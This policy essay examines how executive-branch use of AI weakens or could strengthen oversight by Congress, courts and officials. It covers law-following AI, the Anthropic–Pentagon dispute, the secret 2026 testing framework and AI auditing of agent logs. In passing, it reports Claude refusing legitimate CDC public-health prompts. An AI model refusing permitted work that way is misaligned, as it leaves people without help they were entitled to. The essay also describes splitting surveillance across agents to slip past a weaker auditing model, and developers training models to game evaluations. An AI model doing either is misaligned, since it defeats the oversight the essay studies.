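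The security services are the most serious case, because they can use force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the groups they come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security services. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grew.

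The paper supports this mainly by analogy with oil states, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they don't depend on taxes. It does not estimate how many soldiers or police a government could replace with AI. The AI agents that Rozenshtein discussed with Goldsmith can only operate computers, so a president who wanted to arrest protesters would still need officers.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the leader would benefit for long. They fear that politicians might rely on AI so heavily for advice and for drafting laws that they no longer made the real decisions, leaving a system that nobody directs. Davidson and colleagues are worried instead about AI that obeys one person too well. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on how reliably developers can control what a model will and won't do.

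### Could the software refuse?

If developers can train a model to be loyal, they may also be able to train it to obey the law. Researchers call such a model a law-following AI. Companies already train models to decline some requests and could in principle train them to decline illegal orders the same way.

Models have already refused government users. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The refusals interfered with legitimate public health work, and Anthropic promptly helped the agency get around them. So although a model can refuse an official, the supplier may remove the refusal when its customer complains.

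Deciding what the law requires is harder. If the model defers to the Office of Legal Counsel, the president's own lawyers can approve almost anything. If it applies its own interpretation, it could block elected officials over a question on which judges disagree. Court orders are clearer, so a rule that AI agents must obey them seems more practical. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest researching such a rule, as well as agents that would automatically comply with congressional subpoenas or report abuses to Congress.

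A law-following model would have some advantages over an official. Nobody could threaten its career, and every copy would refuse the same order. But anyone with the weights and enough skill could retrain it and make every copy obey, whereas a president would have to win over human officials one at a time. Congress could require law-following AI by statute, but Rozenshtein points out that the president could veto the bill or interpret the law narrowly.

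### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies a model can also refuse, as Anthropic did in February 2026. According to the district court, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding.

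In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

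Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which the Pentagon's Emil Michael called Anthropic "a hostile party". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," about the contract they were still negotiating.

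The rest of the executive obeyed quickly. The government's purchasing agency moved to suspend Anthropic's models the same day, and the State Department messaged staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury removed the models within a week. Officials at these agencies could have objected or delayed, but they put up little resistance to a ban that a judge later ruled against. This is a reason to doubt how much resistance would be lost if AI replaced human officials.

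Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In Washington, the federal appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases "during an active military conflict". For the time being, Anthropic could work with other agencies but could not get Pentagon contracts.

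On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth used in that case concerns sabotage by adversaries. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access models the Pentagon was running. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

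The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That reasoning could count against law-following AI, since a model that refuses illegal orders is also constrained. However, the court might treat a model that refuses only illegal orders differently, because Anthropic's restrictions covered some uses that may be legal.

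On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

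### Can a supplier replace an official who says no?

An official who refuses an order has usually seen it, whereas Anthropic could only rule out a type of use in advance. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model the Pentagon was already running, and its restrictions existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the person most likely to notice would still have been a Pentagon employee.

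The Pentagon could also switch suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many others that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Replacing thousands of reluctant officials would take much longer. Suppliers would be an effective check only if every company with a good enough model refused.

There is also a democratic objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. An official who refuses an illegal order is enforcing a law that Congress passed, whereas Anthropic's terms went further than the law, and nobody elected Amodei. Another company might set limits that serve its own interests. This is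 a good reason for Congress to write the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons itself, but it does not justify punishing a company for declining to sell. A large company can afford to lose one contract by refusing, but few would risk losing every customer that does business with the military.

The supplier had one advantage over an official. It could argue publicly about unclassified contract terms and pay for two lawsuits, while someone who leaks a classified programme risks prison. Americans learned, without anyone breaking the law, that the Pentagon would not accept a contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance.

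Exclusive access matters because it could end the executive's dependence on suppliers that can refuse it. The executive can already run open-weight models without anyone's permission. If it also trained its own frontier models, it would no longer need AI companies' consent to use its most capable AI. The few employees who trained and directed those models would then be almost the only people able to refuse or report a misuse, so Congress would have more reason to protect them than to protect any other officials.

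## Can the oversight built for earlier secrets work on AI?

Congress and the courts can still use most of the tools they developed for earlier secrets to control what AI the executive buys, but those tools give them less control over how the executive uses it. A spy satellite had one purpose, so approving it largely meant approving its use. An agency that has paid for a general model can give it a new task by typing an instruction, without a new budget request, wiretap or office.

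### What each tool needs in order to work

| Tool | What it needs | Does government AI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of spending | A programme that overseers can count and cut | Yes for chips, data centres and contracts; mostly no for individual uses |
| Notice to selected legislators | A distinct decision that officials know they must report | Yes for a major operation; no for thousands of small uses |
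| Court approval of surveillance | A target, or at least a method, that officials can describe beforehand | Often no, when a model searches records the government already has |
| Inspectors general | Records, and an official who can explain the decision | Possibly better records, but less often a clearly responsible official |
| Records requests and declassification | Documents that survive, make sense later and come out in time | Only if agencies keep the right records, and rarely in time |

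Of the older forms of oversight, Congress's control of spending transfers best to AI. It has to approve most of the spy agencies' money for new chips, and it could require a separate budget line for each data centre, as it once did for expensive intelligence buildings. But once an agency has the computers, using them to look for a journalist's sources costs about as much as using them to summarise travel rules, and both appear in the accounts as computing time.

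Court approval transfers less well to AI. The surveillance law of 1978 required the government to tell a judge whom it wanted to wiretap. Suppose an agency asks a model to search travel records and location data the agency already holds, and to list people likely to organise protests. The agency has no target to name when the search begins, because the search produces the names. Privacy laws limit how agencies use such records, but they don't generally require a judge to approve the search. This gap is older than AI, since the FBI already searches Section 702 data for Americans' messages without a warrant, but AI makes it easy to search many kinds of records at once.

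Inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies they work in. Their main weakness is that the president can dismiss them, which has little to do with technology. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether inspectors general have the skills to oversee AI, and how they could stay independent while the Supreme Court is giving presidents more control over the executive branch.

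The government was slow to declassify even satellite photographs, but a photograph from 1960 still makes sense today. A model's recommendation may not make sense decades later, because unless the agency kept the model's weights, historians could not rerun it to see how different facts would have changed its answer.

The Freedom of Information Act is supposed to be faster. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the best models improve by about 6.6 points on its index in that time, so the answer could easily describe a model the agency has already replaced.

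### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a further problem in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which summarises a 2025 book of the same name. National security decisions are already a black box to outsiders because secrecy hides how officials make them. AI is often a black box too, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot tell why it made a recommendation. When an agency uses AI in a secret programme, overseers struggle to find out what officials decided, and the officials may not fully understand the decision themselves.

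*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's book, explains how this affects particular checks. A government lawyer reviewing a planned raid can ask the officers what they relied on. If software chose the target, the lawyer may be unable to learn which factors it used, or whether a contractor trained it on data the government collected without a required warrant. Some laws also require a judgment that their drafters expected a person to make. Influence over such operations shifts from lawyers to engineers, because engineers decide which outcomes the system should favour.

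Officials have misunderstood simpler technology than AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked, and so described them incorrectly to the surveillance court. The staff of a national commission on AI interviewed many officials who would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". Legislators who hear about a programme a few times a year are unlikely to understand the technology better.

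Deeks calls another result "double unaccountability". After a drone strike that kills civilians, secrecy can keep outsiders from learning whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If an algorithm misidentified the target, even insiders may disagree about whether to blame the officer who relied on it, the engineers or the contractor, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

AI's own opacity matters more for some kinds of AI than for others. Many of Deeks's examples are systems that predict or classify, such as software that identifies threats in drone footage. A language model working as an agent can leave a much fuller record, including the instruction it received, the files it opened and the messages it sent. It can also write out its reasoning, although the written version may omit what determined the answer.

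Human officials' reasoning is hidden in a similar way. The Church Committee could not directly observe why officials put Ralph Abernathy on a watch list, so it relied on documents and testimony. A committee can't put a model under oath, but if the agency has kept the model, the committee can give it the same case with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes, which no investigator can do with a witness.

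Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that the legal standards for delegating decisions, giving reasons for them and reviewing them in court are still tied to human officials. A judge reviewing an agency's decision usually examines the reasons the agency gave. If one model made the decision and another wrote the reasons afterwards, those reasons might satisfy the judge even though they had no influence on the decision.

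Deeks proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve an operation and report it to Congress. This would work for a decision to let software select targets, which somebody has to make, but poorly for everyday use, because no president could approve thousands of small tasks. Deeks also suggests regular reports to Congress, or a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. The joint committee on atomic energy is a mixed precedent, since it was well informed but mostly favoured building more nuclear weapons.

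### Speed, attribution and a divided Congress

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that courts would act too late to stop AI agents. Suppose an agency wrongly decides that 50,000 people no longer qualify for a benefit. Officials closing the cases by hand would need months, and the first people affected could ask a judge to protect the rest. Agents might close all 50,000 cases overnight. The victims could seek a remedy only after losing their benefits, which is harder to get, especially from the federal government.

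A benefits office doesn't have to act as quickly as a president facing incoming missiles. Congress could make it wait 30 days before closing a case, which would give the courts time to intervene. The government can therefore act too fast for the courts only if Congress allows it, except when an enemy forces a quick response, as in defence against a cyberattack.

The government's ability to hide its role is harder to fix. People can usually find out whether the person at their door is a federal officer, although O'Keefe and colleagues note that some immigration agents now wear masks. An AI agent can break into a computer without revealing who controls it, and a victim who can't connect it to the government can't sue the government.

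Secrecy has already prevented some people from challenging surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. AI could extend this problem to people whom the government has harmed but who cannot prove it. Adding judges would not solve it. Congress could require every government AI agent to record its actions under a traceable identity, but an official planning a crime would try to use an agent outside that system.

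Passing such a law would itself be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues repeat an old description of Congress as "a 'they' not an 'it'", and add that its members generally act for their parties rather than the institution. They also ask whether AI could help Congress negotiate laws as well as draft them. It might find wording that both parties could accept, but this wouldn't help when one party prefers no law.

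### What happened to the 2026 testing framework

The government's programme for testing frontier models gave overseers a chance to use the older tools. Before June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tested models with their developers' cooperation and published some of the results. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order on early access, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

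Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was among those who objected. On 26 June he wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing and did not complain about presidential power. He argued that published tests help American researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. His letter shows that members of the president's own party can oppose secrecy about AI for reasons unrelated to the separation of powers.

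The pause continued past the summer. In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought the move might bring attention and money to the unit, whose annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

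CAISI, by then renamed to include "super intelligence", was still publishing guidance on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Outsiders could read how the government thought such tests should work, but not the results of its own tests.

The framework that sets the terms for early access was secret too. The June order classified the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said that although some things were unclassified, that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff went over the framework with companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*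 (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Sources soon told Axios how the framework defines a covered model, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. TechRadar reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation need protection, and a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do deceptively well or badly on them. But the government can protect the tests without hiding the rules. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could also publish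 how many models they have reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for the framework's release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The government quickly produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework "very partly".

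On 30 October the White House's cyber office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found in response to a narrowed request. One was the seven-page framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government claimed three exemptions for that document, including the one for classified information, although the official's remark in August had implied that it was unclassified. A judge can still decide whether the exemptions apply.

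The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now decides, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. Its evidence includes the export controls on Anthropic and the limited first release of GPT-5.6. It imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner before an election, though it gives no evidence that this has happened. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

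The administration's reply that participation is voluntary is stronger in law than in practice. An article in Just Security explains that the order had to be voluntary because courts would block a compulsory licence that had no statute behind it. But the voluntary form also makes the arrangement hard to challenge, because a company that agrees to an informal request has no formal decision to appeal, whereas it could sue if the government refused it a licence. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an objection from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who said "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for the most important technology in the world.

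The dispute over the framework is evidence only about ordinary executive secrecy, because AI's opacity has nothing to do with it. The White House could publish the seven-page text tomorrow, and Congress could press it to do so by withholding money, as it did in 2007 over the office for domestic satellite use. But these remedies are slow. In October two Democratic senators were still demanding answers about industry's influence on the unreleased text, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). By early December, four months after officials finished the framework, there had been time for four consecutive 30-day previews under rules the public had not seen.

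### How AI could help overseers

Government by AI could be easier to oversee than government by people. In 1975 the Senate needed a retired official's memory to reconstruct the telegram programme. An AI agent can keep a timestamped record of every instruction and action, which a committee could search for a senator's name in seconds.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest designing the executive's AI to send updates to selected committees in real time. They also ask whether a separate AI could audit it without revealing secrets. For example, an auditing model could read all of an intelligence agency's logs and give a committee only the number of searches that concerned Americans and the number of those that lacked approval. The committee would have to choose or test the model itself, since an auditor supplied by the agency might overlook whatever the agency wanted it to.

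Courts could also benefit from AI. Judges have often deferred to agencies partly because agencies know more about their subjects. The Supreme Court reduced that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the traditional reason for it would still hold if AI gave judges comparable expertise.

Congress could make agencies keep logs by refusing to fund any AI system that does not record its actions in a form that auditors can read and nobody can alter. The June memorandum already uses contract conditions for the executive's benefit, to keep suppliers from disabling models. An agency might avoid a condition on purchased models by downloading an open-weight model, but it would still need computers, so a condition on funding for computing would be harder to avoid.

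O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of Congress approving individual systems for particular functions. The government's list contains thousands of uses, so Congress could realistically do this only for the most dangerous ones.

Outsiders may struggle to get any records agencies keep. In September 2026 the news organisation The War Horse sued the Pentagon for refusing to disclose how senior military officials used generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

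### A committee reads a year of logs

Suppose a Senate committee receives a year of logs from an agency that runs 10,000 agents, as in the earlier calculation, for a total of 87.6 million hours. If each agent records 20 actions an hour, the logs contain

87.6 million × 20 ≈ 1.75 billion entries.

A person reading one entry every ten seconds can read 720,000 in a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, a staff of 50 would need almost 49 years to read every entry.

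Now suppose the committee has a model as good as the agency's, and one action in a million, or about 1,750 in total, is improper. The model catches 95 percent of these, or about 1,660, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the proper actions, or about 175,000. Checking the roughly 177,000 flagged entries at ten minutes each takes 29,500 hours, or about three and a half months for a staff of 50. More than 99 percent of the flags are false alarms, but the committee finds most of the abuses. These rates are invented, and a model that raised ten times as many false alarms would keep the staff busy for almost three years.

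The committee would not always need the newest model for this, because a search for a senator's name is easy to spot. It might need one if the agency used a better model to disguise its work. One agent could list a senator's donors, another could look up their travel, and a third could combine the results in a file labelled as event planning. Each step would look harmless, and a weaker model might not connect them, so exclusive access to the best model could help the agency hide what it was doing.

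Tools equal to the agency's would not reveal actions the agency never logged. The committee could compare the logs with the agency's computing bills. If the agency had paid for 87.6 million agent-hours and handed over records of 80 million, it would have to account for the other 7.6 million. But a small team using a few unlisted chips would not noticeably change the totals.

Even a complete log may not show whether an action was proper. Suppose an entry shows that an agent opened a journalist's travel records on an official's instruction. The official may have been investigating a real threat or looking for the source of an embarrassing story. If nobody wrote the reason down, the committee still has to question the official.

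The review also comes after the event. If AI agents wrongly closed 50,000 benefit cases in February and the committee found out the following January, the agency could restore the payments, but some people might already have lost their homes. Continuous auditing could shorten the delay to hours, but a congressional committee cannot order an agency to stop. Congress would have to pass a law in advance requiring the agents to pause when an audit found a serious violation and to stay paused until a judge had reviewed the case.
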